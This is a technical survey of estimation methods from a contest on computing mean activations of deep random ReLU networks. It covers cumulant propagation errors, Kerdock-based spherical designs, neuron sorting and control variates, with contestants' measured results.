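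The error in the last row of Henry's table comes only from the final layer. The full calculation's error is 52 times as large. If all 32 layers added independent errors of the final layer's size, the total would be only 32 times as large, so some earlier layers probably add more. hyojun_kwon's measurements support this. Supplying the true averages for the first 8 layers removed 56 per cent of the avoidable error, and supplying them for the first 12 removed 71 per cent. Many neurons still switch in these early layers.

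The balance between doubling and halving is a special feature of the contest's networks. The error fell when trim_qewas added a constant to every weighted sum, so that more or fewer than half of the neurons were off. A constant of just 0.15 made the error six times smaller. Real networks usually have such constants, so the results at depth 32 may overstate how badly the same calculation would do on them.

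### Why correcting one quantity can backfire

In Henry's table, replacing the calculated variances with the true ones surprisingly tripled the error. The same replacement made the error ten times larger in hyojun_kwon's version of the calculation and 8.5 times larger in trim_qewas's.

Suppose, for example, that the calculated mean of a weighted sum is too high and its standard deviation is too low. A neuron's average output rises with both, so the two errors partly offset each other. Correcting only the standard deviation leaves the error in the mean with its full effect on the calculated average output.

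Correcting the whole covariance matrix did less harm, and sometimes reduced the error. Henry's error rose by two thirds. trim_qewas's error fell by 9 per cent after the constants in the rest of the estimator were refitted. hyojun_kwon's error fell by 32 per cent, but only when a learned correction also kept the averages close to their true values.

Formulas that are more accurate for a single layer have also failed to improve the full calculation. Henry corrected each neuron's average output using its true third and fourth cumulants, as in the Hermite series. For a single layer with true inputs, this reduced the squared error of the averages from 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, but using it in every layer of the full calculation raised the final error from 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁵. hyojun_kwon replaced the corrected bell curve with a skewed distribution that has the same first three cumulants.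 This was 28 per cent more accurate for a single layer but slightly less accurate over all 32. The improvement was about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per layer, while the averages from earlier layers already had a squared error of about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

According to the census, amalgonim found that several reports of these corrections failing were due to a sign error in the third-cumulant term, which is negative when a neuron's mean is positive. With the right sign and true cumulants, correcting only the last layer reduced its error about tenfold, to 8.9 × 10⁻⁸. Adding fourth-order terms reduced it to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, but further terms increased it, consistent with Wu and colleagues' expectation that the series for ReLU doesn't converge. Correcting every layer still made the results worse, even with the right sign.

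Henry also measured how random and systematic errors affect the final result. Henry's contest entry estimated some cumulants from 4,096 sampled runs, so those estimates were noisy. A filter that shrank the noisiest estimates removed 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ of random error from the final result but added 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ of systematic error, 16 times as much. Random errors in different layers partly cancel, but shrinking pushes every layer in the same direction. Nobody has derived the cancellation from the equations, and the ratio comes from one filter in one estimator, so it could be quite different for another correction.

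Fitting the corrections to the calculation's own mistakes did work. Henry fitted 16 coefficients per layer on 40 training networks, one layer at a time. Each layer's inputs came from the calculation with all earlier corrections applied, rather than from the true values, so the fit took account of errors that later layers would cancel. On 56 networks not used in the design, the error fell from 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.1 × 10⁻⁶. Plain sampling with the whole budget is still about 13 times more accurate.

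Henry's August addendum to *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* reports that the corrections don't need to depend on the layer number. A version that instead used measurements of how far the network had settled did about as well, with 128 coefficients rather than 512. Both versions also worked on networks with 48 and 64 layers, and the error was lower at 64 layers than at 32. The network's statistics hardly change after about layer 30, so the last set of corrections remains roughly right. Greater depth therefore doesn't have to increase the error if the accumulation of error is limited.

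### The factor of 0.992

Much of the accumulated error arises because nearly all the calculated averages are too large by the same percentage. The contestant pscamillo multiplied them by 0.9921 and cut the squared error to about a third. Choosing the factor on some networks and testing it on others gave the same value to within 0.0001. At this depth, this single multiplication per neuron matched the accuracy pscamillo got from K = 3, with one five-hundredth of the computation.

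Even a change of less than one per cent has a large effect on the error. The true averages have a mean square of about 0.96, so an excess of 0.8 per cent adds about 0.96 × 0.008², or 6 × 10⁻⁵, to the squared error. That is as large as the entire error Henry measured for covariance propagation.

Later layers do not remove such an excess, because ReLU and the weight matrices both preserve proportions. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z). If the calculated values at one layer are all 0.8 per cent too large, they remain so in every later layer. Tails heavier than a bell curve's explain why the calculation gives values that are too large, but not why the excess is 0.8 per cent.

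*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that andrei_bulzan found almost the same factor, 0.99278, while calibrating a different estimator, so it is unlikely to be an accident of pscamillo's code. jamesrahenry calls the correction the one clear win for pure calculation and asks readers for an explanation. Even so, pscamillo's corrected estimate had a raw error of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, 40 times that of plain sampling with the whole budget.

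### How far perfect averages and covariances would go

Oracle tests can also show whether a line of work is worth pursuing. If an estimator misses the target even when given the true value of some quantity, a better way of calculating that quantity will not reach the target either. trim_qewas applied this reasoning to 54 families of methods, which took about 15 minutes of computing for each.

The most important test supplied the calculation with the true averages and covariances at every layer, on 48 networks. trim_qewas's entry blends the calculation with a sampled estimate and had an adjusted score of 1.855 × 10⁻⁷. With the true values, the calculation's squared error fell 31-fold and the blend's score improved 3.4-fold, to 5.5 × 10⁻⁸. That would have put the entry in about fifth place, with a score 7.7 times that of the second-place entry. A perfect formula for a single layer, with the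 rest of the calculation unchanged, would have improved the score by only 3 per cent.

A second contestant, keenanpepper, had trained a neural network to do the propagation and ran the same kind of test on it. jamesrahenry reports that the raw error fell to 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, which was 4.7 times better than sampling with equal computation. The contest score was only 1.4 to 2.0 times better, because both methods were close to the lower limit on the compute factor. keenanpepper concluded that all the remaining work on such calculations could improve the score by about a factor of two.

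The results of 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ look far apart because the first is an adjusted score for a blend with sampling, while the second is a raw error for the calculation alone. trim_qewas's calculation alone had a raw error of 2.34 × 10⁻⁵, and dividing this by 31 gives 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. The two tests therefore agree to within 7 per cent on the same measure. Henry's corresponding figure, from the last row of the table, was 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

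At the lowest possible compute factor, a raw error of 8 × 10⁻⁷ scores 8 × 10⁻⁸. Contestants had nearly reached that score with sampling methods, without perfect knowledge of any quantity. This is good reason to doubt that averages and covariances alone would produce a winning entry.

trim_qewas went further and argued that no method based on moments (averages of products of the neurons' values) could reach first place. Adding the true third and fourth cumulants of each neuron gave a score of 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ in a test on 12 networks, and a different way of estimating it gave 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The leader at the time had 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. But AIcrowd later removed the two leading entries, and the best score left on the public leaderboard was 1.85 × 10⁻⁸. By either estimate, perfect cumulants up to the fourth would have beaten it. The stronger conclusion therefore no longer holds, although nobody knew how to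 calculate those cumulants accurately enough.

### Compressing the fourth cumulant

The errors that accumulate across layers come largely from ignoring higher cumulants in each layer, so describing those cumulants better should slow the accumulation. Team Puffi's estimator provides evidence that it does. Henry therefore went too far in concluding, from the small error of a single layer, that missing higher cumulants were not the real problem at depth 32.

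A layer of 256 neurons has about four billion fourth cumulants, and ARC's factorised version of K = 4 would need on the order of a hundred times the Phase 1 budget. Team Puffi kept the K = 3 calculation and replaced the full set of fourth cumulants with an approximation built from at most four matrices.

The idea comes from cosmology. A density fluctuation much longer than the region that astronomers survey makes the whole region slightly denser or emptier, which changes how strongly everything inside it varies. In a simplified version, the values h have a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance matrix C₀ + δB. The single random number δ has mean 0 and variance s², and the matrix B describes how the covariances respond to it. For any fixed δ, the average of a product of four values is a sum over the three ways of pairing them up. Averaging over δ and subtracting what a normal distribution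 with covariance C₀ would give leaves

κ(h_i, h_j, h_k, h_l) = s² (B_ij B_kl + B_ik B_jl + B_il B_jk)

One matrix of n² numbers therefore determines all n⁴ fourth cumulants. For example, when n = 1, C₀ = B = 1, and δ is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5, the formula gives 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Direct calculation gives the same result. The average fourth power is 3 × (1.5² + 0.5²)/2 = 3.75, and subtracting 3, the average fourth power of a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, leaves 0.75.

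Cipo, writing for the team, describes an algorithm that uses up to four such matrices per layer. One is the covariance matrix, which represents inputs that make all the values in a layer larger or smaller together. The algorithm rebuilds the matrices after every ReLU from the averages, covariances and third cumulants. A small table of coefficients, fitted beforehand on other random networks, sets how much each one counts. A small neural network also corrects the drift in the averages.

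Cipo compared the methods on the same 30 networks. The error at layer 32 was 77 per cent lower than with K = 3 and 48 per cent lower than with K = 4. The other methods' raw errors in the table are calculated from Cipo's ratios. The last column shows how fast the error divided by V grew between layers 8 and 32, as a fitted power of the depth L.

| Method | Raw error at layer 32 | Computation, in budgets | Growth with depth |
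|---|---|---|---|
| K = 3 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.37 | L^2.7 |
| K = 4 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 100 | L^4.1 |
| Team Puffi's estimator | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.50 | L^2.2 |
| Plain sampling | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | none |
| Sampling with the best chosen inputs | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | not given |

The powers for K = 3 and K = 4 are close to the L³ and L⁴ that Wu and colleagues conjectured. The K = 4 calculation was the most accurate in the early layers, but its error grew so fast that Team Puffi's calculation became more accurate in later layers. Cipo's operation count for K = 3 is much lower than the two budgets that Wu and colleagues' formula suggests, partly because flopscope counts operations differently.

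To check where the gain came from, Cipo switched off only the fourth-cumulant approximation. The error nearly tripled, to 7.7 × 10⁻⁶, and rose on all 30 networks. Cipo had originally fitted the coefficients to reproduce measured fourth cumulants. In a later experiment on an earlier version of the estimator, Cipo instead fitted them to the correction that the next layer's averages needed, which lowered the error by a further 14 per cent. This result is consistent with what other contestants found about cancelling errors.

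The method is still about eight times less accurate than the best sampling rule in the comparison. Its fitted coefficients apply only to random networks of this kind, and it has no bound on its error. In the contest it scored 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, against 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ for Team Puffi's other entry, which relies mainly on sampling. The team put the method forward anyway because they wanted to try something more mechanistic.

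### The depth at which calculation and sampling tie

Wu and colleagues had beaten sampling in wide, shallow networks, but the calculation lost in Phase 1. keenanpepper asked whether width or depth explained the difference. In August, jamesrahenry answered by comparing the uncorrected calculation with plain sampling on a grid of five widths and seven depths, using equal computation for both. At width n, sampling got 2n runs, which take about as many operations as covariance propagation's two matrix products per layer.

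Both width and depth mattered. With 12 layers, the calculation won at every width. In wider networks it kept its lead to a greater depth:

| Width | Depth at which the methods tied | Depth expected if it grows as √n |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | below 24 | 16 |
| 128 | about 24 | 23 |
| 256 | about 32 | 32 (reference point) |
| 512 | between 32 and 48 | 45 |
| 1,024 | 48 or more | 64 |

The last column follows from the conjecture of Wu and colleagues. For K = 2 they expect an error of about c₂(L/n)² times V, while 2n sampled runs have an error of V/(2n). The two errors are equal at depth L = √(n/(2c₂)), so this depth should grow with the square root of the width. Setting this depth to 32 at width 256 gives values that fit all the other measurements, although the measurements are too coarse to be a strict test.

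For networks of the exact Phase 1 shape, the median ratio of covariance propagation's error to sampling's was 1.04 at a budget of 512 runs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.38. The two methods were roughly tied, and jamesrahenry wondered whether the organisers had deliberately placed the contest on the boundary between conditions that favour one method and conditions that favour the other. But Phase 1 allowed 64,850 runs, and only sampling could use the other 99 per cent of that budget to reduce its error further.

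## Sampling with carefully chosen inputs

The leading published entries in Phase 1 therefore used most of their computation to run the network, but chose the inputs carefully instead of drawing them independently. Plain sampling scores V × c/B, so they could improve on it by lowering V, the variance per run, or c, the computation per run.

### Separating length from direction

The contest's networks have no biases, the constants that many networks add to each weighted sum. Multiplying the input to a weight matrix or a ReLU by any positive number c multiplies the output by c, so the whole network f satisfies f(cx) = c f(x).

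Now write the input as x = r u, where r is its length and u is its direction, a point on the unit sphere. For independent standard normal inputs, every direction is equally likely and the length doesn't depend on the direction. The average output is therefore a product:

E[f(x)] = E[r f(u)] = E[r] × E[f(u)]

The average length is exactly √2 Γ((n+1)/2)/Γ(n/2), where Γ extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (skibidi toilet, 2026) gives its value at n = 256 as 15.98438. An entry can set all its inputs to this length and estimate only the average over directions.

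Fixing the length removes little error by itself. The average squared length is 256, so the variance of the length is 256 − 15.98438², or 0.50, and a typical input is within about 4 per cent of the average length. This variation accounts for roughly 0.002 of the output variance of 0.042, so removing it should reduce the error by about 5 per cent. *Three levers that work, a budget argument that was wrong* (amalgonim, 2026) reports a measured gain of 1.014 (the error of plain sampling divided by the new error) on 24 networks. The split is useful mainly because it leaves an average over a sphere, which mathematicians have studied for a long time.

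### Opposite pairs

A common improvement to sampling is to run the network on both u and −u. Any function is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when the input does, and an even part, which doesn't. Averaging the two outputs cancels the odd part exactly.

The gain depends on the correlation ρ between the two outputs. The average of a pair has variance V(1 + ρ)/2, while the average of two independent runs has variance V/2, so pairing improves the error by a factor of 1/(1 + ρ). For a single neuron with a standard normal input, ρ is −0.47 and the gain is 1.88. Little of this correlation is left after 32 layers. *A technique census of Phase 1* gives measured values of −0.03 to −0.05, for a gain of 3 to 5 per cent.

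Contestants measured different gains. With the length fixed as well, amalgonim found almost no improvement (1.007), while skibidi toilet found 1.45 on 30 other networks. andrei_bulzan reported 1.14 for opposite pairs. The correlations and the variance of the length together suggest about 1.1, so 1.45 looks too high. Small tests can easily give misleading results because errors differ so much between networks.

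### Lattices and other evenly spread points

Independent random points leave clumps and gaps. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods place the points more evenly, for example on a lattice. Coordinate j of point i is then the fractional part of

i × g_j/N + s_j

where N is the number of points, the g_j are fixed multipliers, and the s_j are random shifts. Each coordinate takes N evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, and well-chosen multipliers also spread out the combinations of coordinates. The entry folds the interval in half, so that its two ends match, and converts the values to a bell curve. Because of the random shifts, the estimate has no systematic error.

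In amalgonim's comparison, with 6,178 runs per network, the lattice gave a gain of 1.73. Adding opposite pairs reduced this to 1.46, because the mirror images replaced points that the lattice had spread more evenly. The contestant omer_kiraz also found that mirroring made a lattice worse. This contestant's multipliers came from square roots of primes, and replacing them with another standard choice doubled the raw error.

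A later test by amalgonim suggests that the lattice helps by making the averages of simple polynomials of the inputs, such as x₁² and x₁x₂, more accurate. The test used whitening, a linear transformation that gives the sampled inputs exactly the right covariance matrix. Whitening alone gave a gain of 2.00 ± 0.32, and adding the lattice brought no further improvement, so both methods seem to work in the same way.

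### Exact treatment of the first layers

An exact formula gives the average output of each first-layer neuron. An entry can shift the neuron's sampled values so that their average matches the exact one. In one of amalgonim's tests, this correction gave a gain of about 1.055. In the comparison with 6,178 runs, adding it to an entry that already combined a lattice, opposite pairs and whitening raised the total gain from 1.717 to 1.755.

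A further test shows why the gain is so small. amalgonim set the sampled averages at one layer to their true values and then continued the runs. This reduced the final error by a factor of only 1.11 at the first layer, compared with 48.6 at layer 30 of 32. Each layer contributes between 2 and 4 per cent of the final error, so removing the error added at any one layer has little effect.

skibidi toilet also corrected the second layer. For two first-layer neurons with weights a and b, and an angle θ between these two lists of weights, the exact average product of their outputs is

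(|a| |b|/2π) × (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

where |a| is the length of a. These averages give the exact variance of every weighted sum in the second layer, and the entry rescales its sampled values to match.

The correction has to be very accurate. When skibidi toilet introduced an error of 0.195 per cent into these variances, the final squared error became 4.2 times as large. Such an error makes the values about 0.1 per cent too large, and in a network without biases the outputs are then too large by the same proportion. This adds about 0.96 × 0.001², or roughly 10⁻⁶, to a squared error of only about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

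Opposite pairs also save computation in the second layer. Let z = W₁x be the first layer's weighted sums for an input x. For the opposite input they are −z, and ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z. Therefore

W₂ ReLU(−z) = W₂ ReLU(z) − (W₂W₁)x

The entry has already calculated the first term on the right. The second is a single matrix applied to the original input, which takes very little computation for the directions the best entries use.

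### Directions at equal angles

If whitening works by making polynomials of degree 2 average correctly, the next step is to do the same for higher degrees. A spherical t-design is a set of directions over which every polynomial of degree up to t has exactly the same average as over the whole sphere. Using opposite pairs already makes the odd degrees average correctly, so the next degree to match is 4.

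amalgonim considered this and concluded that it would take too many points. Each direction in 256 dimensions has 255 adjustable angles, and matching all polynomials of degree 4 imposes about 183 million conditions. Dividing one by the other gives 718,229 directions, eleven times what the budget allows. But this count assumes that each adjustable angle can satisfy only one condition, and a highly symmetrical set can satisfy many at once. Calderbank, Cameron, Kantor and Seidel had described a suitable construction in 1997, and in 256 dimensions it needs only 66,048 directions.

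The set consists of orthonormal bases. An orthonormal basis in n dimensions is a set of n directions that are all at right angles to each other, like the coordinate axes. Two such bases are mutually unbiased if every direction of one has an inner product of 1/√n or −1/√n with every direction of the other. (The inner product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them.)

In two dimensions, the coordinate axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) form one basis. The diagonals (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 form another. Every axis has an inner product of 1/√2 or −1/√2 with every diagonal, so the two bases are mutually unbiased. These four vectors and their opposites give eight directions, spaced 45 degrees apart around the circle.

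Adding the second basis makes the averages more accurate. For example, x₁⁴ averages 3/8 over the whole circle. It averages 1/2 over the two axes and their opposites, which is a third too high, and 1/4 over the two diagonals and their opposites. Over all eight directions, it averages exactly 3/8.

In 256 dimensions there can be up to 129 (n/2 + 1) mutually unbiased bases. Counting each basis vector and its opposite, 129 bases give 129 × 256 × 2 = 66,048 directions. No two of these directions are close together, because those in the same basis are perpendicular or opposite, and those in different bases have an inner product of 1/16 or −1/16, which puts them within 4 degrees of perpendicular.

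A short calculation confirms that the set is exact at degree 4. For any direction u in the set, the calculation adds up the fourth powers of its inner products with all 66,048 directions. The direction u and its opposite contribute 1 each, and the rest of its basis contributes nothing. The 65,536 directions in the other 128 bases contribute (1/16)⁴, or 1/65,536, each, for a total of 1. The full sum is therefore 3, and the average is 3/66,048. This equals the average over the whole sphere, 3/(n(n + 2)), because n = 256 and 256 × 258 = 66,048. By a known theorem, this equality guarantees that the set gives the correct average for every polynomial of degree 4.

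At degree 6 the same sum is about 2.004, while an exact set of this size would need 0.058. Rearranging the directions cannot fix this, because u and its opposite already contribute 2. skibidi toilet calculates that a set would need at least 2.86 million directions to be exact at degree 6.

The output of a ReLU network isn't a polynomial, but it can be split into parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. The set averages the parts up to degree 5 exactly, so its error comes only from degree 6 and above. With 66,048 runs, skibidi toilet found that this error was 36 per cent lower than with random directions in opposite pairs.

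### From the Kerdock code to a fast first layer

The Kerdock code, from the theory of error-correcting codes, supplies 128 of the bases. They come from the Walsh–Hadamard matrix H, a 256-by-256 table of 1s and −1s whose rows are perpendicular to each other. Flipping the signs of some columns and dividing by 16 gives an orthonormal basis. Two sign patterns give mutually unbiased bases if their entry-by-entry product has an inner product of 16 or −16 with every row of H. The Kerdock code contains 128 sign patterns, every pair of which has this property. The coordinate axes are the 129th basis.

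This structure makes the first layer fast to compute. Multiplying a list of 256 numbers by H in the ordinary way takes about 65,000 additions and subtractions. The fast Walsh–Hadamard transform works in stages, each of which replaces pairs of numbers a and b with a + b and a − b. Because 256 is 2⁸, the transform needs eight stages of 256 operations, or 2,048 in total. Flopscope also counts the multiplications in the ordinary method, so by its count the fast transform uses 64 times fewer operations.

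The first layer is only one of 32, so contestants also had to speed up the others. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) uses the Strassen–Winograd method, which splits each matrix into four blocks and multiplies two matrices with seven block products instead of eight. Applied recursively five times, the method needs 16,807 (7⁵) small products instead of 32,768 (8⁵). On the same 100 networks, this reduced the share of the budget used from 99 to 64 per cent. The raw error stayed at 2.28 × 10⁻⁷, so the whole 1.54-fold improvement in the score came from using less compute.

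Using fewer bases didn't improve the score. With plain sampling, the number of runs cancels out of the score, but a partial set of bases is no longer exact at degree 4. skibidi toilet found that 97 bases gave 1.44 times the error of all 129, while having fewer runs would alone explain only a factor of 1.33. skye_nygaard found a larger penalty at 96 bases, but had stored the test networks' weights at low precision, which may have affected the result.

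### Two theorems on optimality

Two contestants reported proofs that these directions are the best possible, or nearly so, within a certain class. Both proofs concern an idealised network of infinite width. For such networks there is an exact formula for the average product of a neuron's outputs at two directions, where the average is over the random weights. If the directions have inner product ρ, one layer changes it to

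T(ρ) = (√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ) ρ)/π

and L layers apply T a total of L times. The expected squared error of a set of directions is the average of the resulting function over all pairs in the set, minus a constant. A good set therefore keeps this average low.

The theorem in *The missing basis was not the mechanism* (ely2sh, 2026) covers sets made of two or more orthonormal bases and their opposites, all equally weighted. For a given number of bases, the expected error is lowest exactly when every pair of bases is mutually unbiased, if such a set exists. This holds for any number of layers.

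In the proof, including opposites leaves only even powers of ρ, all with positive or zero coefficients, so the function is a curve in ρ² that bends upwards. The squared inner products between one direction and a whole basis add up to 1, by Pythagoras's theorem, so their average is always 1/n. With that average fixed, the curve's average height over these values is lowest when they are all equal. Two bases are mutually unbiased when all the squared inner products between them are equal.

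ely2sh then tested the prediction on 200 networks of the contest's shape that had played no part in the design, each with 16 orientations of the directions. The error was 1.29 times higher with randomly oriented bases and 1.36 times higher with a Sobol sequence, another evenly spread set of points. The theory had predicted the right order but smaller differences, 1.19 and 1.24.

In the other theorem, according to *A technique census of Phase 1*, kaileh57 compares the set with every fixed rule that uses at most 66,048 directions and gives none of them a negative weight. For a 32-layer network of infinite width, no such rule can have an expected error more than 0.0233 per cent below that of the 129 bases. The proof bounds the error of every such rule with a degree-5 polynomial that lies below the function of ρ. kaileh57 checked the numerical part with interval arithmetic, which bounds the rounding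 errors.

This result applies to error averaged over random networks, for rules that have no negative weights and are fixed before the program sees the network. It places no limit on savings in computation. The idealised error was 2.43 × 10⁻⁷, while kaileh57's entry had a graded error of 2.09 × 10⁻⁷, so the theory overestimates the error on the actual test networks by about 16 per cent.

Adapting the directions to each network could reduce the error much more. ely2sh rotated the set in ten ways, and the error on a single network varied by a factor of 2.9 to 5.4. According to the census, Team Puffi used the true averages to pick the 38 best bases for each network and reached an error of 5.47 × 10⁻⁸. andrei_bulzan used the true averages to choose a separate weight for each basis and removed 96 per cent of the error. Neither found a way to choose good bases or weights without knowing the true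 averages.

Choosing a favourable orientation on the public test networks doesn't work either, because every orientation has the same expected error on a new network. skibidi toilet gained 17.7 per cent this way, then found that the entire gain was luck.

konstantin_baltsat (2026) acknowledges in *Public #16 → #40 despite a better score* that a fixed set of inputs still has a systematic error on any particular network. skibidi toilet instead randomly reorders the coordinates and flips their signs for each network. A test with 32 such orientations for each of eight networks detected no systematic error.

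### The disputed last basis

Contestants disagree about how much it helps to add the coordinate axes to the 128 Kerdock bases as a 129th basis. Team Puffi, in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, found that this lowered the error by 19 per cent. ely2sh found an improvement of 0.9 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent.

The question matters for explaining why the method works. Only the complete set is exact at degree 4. Error Correction Zoo's *Kerdock spherical code* describes the set with n² points (65,536 at this width) as a 3-design. ely2sh submitted this smaller set believing it was a 5-design, then discovered the mistake and found that correcting it hardly helped.

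The evidence favours the smaller figure. The theory for infinitely wide networks predicts 0.93 per cent, most of which comes from having 0.8 per cent more directions. The fourth-power sum also supports the smaller figure, since its average with 128 bases is only half a per cent too high. ely2sh also tested many more cases than Team Puffi, which used one set of 50 networks that it had already worked with and calls the comparison exploratory.

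Chance could explain the larger figure if Team Puffi's two sets had different orientations. The average error over 50 networks has an uncertainty of about 10 per cent, so two independent averages could easily differ by 19 per cent. If the 128 shared bases had the same orientation in both sets, a difference that large would be much harder to explain by chance. The two teams had not resolved the disagreement when the census was updated in August.

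### Sorting the neurons

By the later layers, many neurons are on for nearly every input or off for nearly every input. Team SOX (the contestants natasha_stewart and yangxinyu_xie) used this to avoid unnecessary computation. Their entry estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each neuron's weighted sum and sorts the neurons by μ/σ:

- **Always off (below −3):** the output is practically always zero, so the entry leaves the neuron out.
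- **Always on (above 3):** ReLU changes nothing, so the average output is the average of the weighted sum. The entry can calculate it from the previous layer's averages with one multiplication, however many runs it uses.
- **Uncertain (in between):** the entry runs the neuron on every sampled input.

A small number of preliminary runs then corrects neurons near the boundaries. Several later entries adopted the same scheme or a variant of it.

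Leaving out neurons in every layer removes both rows and columns from the weight matrices, so computation falls faster than the number of neurons. If 210 of 256 neurons remain in each layer, a matrix product takes about (210/256)², or 67 per cent, of the original computation. skibidi toilet's entry makes 1,344 preliminary runs, leaves out neurons that are on in five or fewer of them, and typically keeps 200 to 220 per layer. It replaces each omitted neuron with a reduced version of its average from the preliminary runs. Keeping every neuron would have lowered the error by only 1.9 per cent and taken 45 per cent more computation.

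Some of the remaining neurons are off in most runs, so skibidi toilet's entry does the multiplication for them only in the runs where they are on. This gives the same answer and saves a further 14 per cent of the operations.

ely2sh measured what happens when an entry leaves out too many neurons. With 1,024 preliminary runs, raising the cut-off from one activation to eight narrowed the layers from 215 neurons to 205 and barely changed the error. At 16 activations the width was 199 and the error had doubled. At 64 the width was 184 and the error was more than 50 times its original size. A neuron that is on for only one or two inputs in a hundred can therefore still matter a great deal to later layers.

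Sorting reduces computation but not the sampling error. Team SOX found that the always-on neurons account for 74 per cent of the squared error in the final layer, even though they are the easiest to calculate. Their averages depend directly on the averages of the previous layer, so errors in those averages pass through in full.

### The graded entries compared

The table shows published Phase 1 entries and their results on the 50 public networks. The share of the budget is the adjusted score divided by the raw error.

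| Entry | Inputs | Raw error | Share of budget | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | independent | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.00 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| omer_kiraz | lattice | 1.06 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.31 | 3.33 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Team SOX | sampled, with sorted neurons | 2.18 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.71 | 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
| skye_nygaard | 129 bases | 2.42 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.64 | 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
| pranay212 | orthogonal array | 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.80 | 1.23 × 10⁻⁷ |
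| ely2sh | 128 bases | 2.30 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.47 | 1.08 × 10⁻⁷ |
| kaileh57 | 129 bases | 2.09 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.46 | 9.69 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Team Puffi | 129 bases | 1.89 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.48 | 9.09 × 10⁻⁸ |
| skibidi toilet | 129 bases | 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.42 | 8.55 × 10⁻⁸ |

Team Puffi's result also includes a control variate, calculated partly from the weights. *My Approach Write-Up for the submission 327651* (pranay212, 2026) describes the entry with the lowest raw error in the table. The entry uses directions whose coordinates are all 1/16 or −1/16. The signs come from an orthogonal array, so every combination of signs occurs equally often in any four coordinates. The entry runs about 112,000 of these directions, compared with 66,048 for the complete set of bases. The extra runs more than account for its lower error, so the array is probably no better per run.

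The order of the last four entries is uncertain, because the differences between them are no larger than chance could produce on 50 networks. On 100 new networks, skibidi toilet's entry scored 1.07 × 10⁻⁷, about 25 per cent worse than on the public ones but still six times better than plain sampling. Better directions and exact corrections lowered the variance per run by a factor of about 2.4, and more efficient arithmetic and sorting lowered the computation per run by a factor of about 2.5.

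### How far these methods use the weights

AIcrowd introduces the contest by arguing that an algorithm that uses a network's weights should do better than one that only observes its outputs. The Phase 1 entries only partly support this. Their largest measured gain in accuracy came from the 129 bases, which are the same for every network, so someone who could only choose inputs and observe outputs could use them too if they knew the network had no biases.

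The exact first-layer averages use the weights, but they improve accuracy by only a few per cent. Sorting uses the values inside the network and the faster matrix products use the weights, but both mainly reduce the computation needed for the runs. These entries are therefore white-box methods in a limited sense, and ARC is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, according to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*.

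The entries exploit structure that all random networks of this kind share. Knowing that a network scales with its input, and that its random weights favour no direction, reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of two or three. The reduction is far larger in ARC's example in *Competing with sampling*, where knowing that three particular conditions are independent reduces the number from 10¹⁸ to about three million. The entries' advantage may not carry over to trained networks. As skibidi toilet notes, biases break the exact split between length and direction, and trained weights favour some directions.

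These methods also don't help with the rare failures that motivate ARC. A set of 66,048 evenly spread directions would almost certainly miss them, just as random ones would. Sorting could even hide such a failure, because a neuron that detects the trigger would be off in all the preliminary runs, so the entry would leave it out. Leaving out such neurons has almost no effect on the average output of a random network, but in a dangerous network it would remove the part that ARC most wants to find.

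## Combining calculation, sampling and learned corrections

At 32 layers, calculating the final averages from the weights was far less accurate than sampling them. The calculations were much more accurate in the early and middle layers, so several contestants sampled the last layer and corrected the result using calculated averages for an earlier layer.

### Control variates

The correction is a control variate, which Lam and Wang, in *Control Variates Beyond Mean*, describe as a powerful way to reduce the variance of a Monte Carlo estimate. It needs a second quantity Y that varies together with the output X and has a known average. If the sampled average of Y comes out too high, the sampled average of X is probably off too, and an estimator can subtract the likely error:

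corrected average = X̄ − β (Ȳ − E[Y])

Here X̄ and Ȳ are the sampled averages. The best value of β is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of Y. With this value, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times the variance of X̄, where ρ is the correlation between X and Y.

For example, if a neuron's weighted sum z is standard normal, its output is X = ReLU(z), and z can serve as the control because its mean is exactly zero. The covariance of X and z is 1/2 and the variance of z is 1, so β = 1/2. If four runs give z = 1.2, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3, the outputs average 0.575, well above the true mean of 0.399. The four values of z average 0.45, which is also above their true mean of zero, so the estimator subtracts half of 0.45 and gets 0.35, which is much closer. Because ρ² is 0.73 for this neuron, the control removes 73 per cent of the variance.

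This control is useless once an entry runs opposite pairs of inputs, because z and −z already average to zero. Better sets of inputs rule out more controls, so a control that still helps a good sampler has to come from inside the network. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, kaileh57 proved that every polynomial of the input direction up to degree 5 is useless as a control on the complete set of 129 bases, because the set averages it exactly. qi_zhang5 found the same pattern by experiment: one control reduced the error by a factor of 1.42 with independent inputs, but only 1.04 with evenly spread ones.

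### A middle layer as the control

Every sampled run passes through the middle layers, so we can get sampled averages for those layers without extra runs. Their true averages are unknown, but a calculation from the weights can approximate them.

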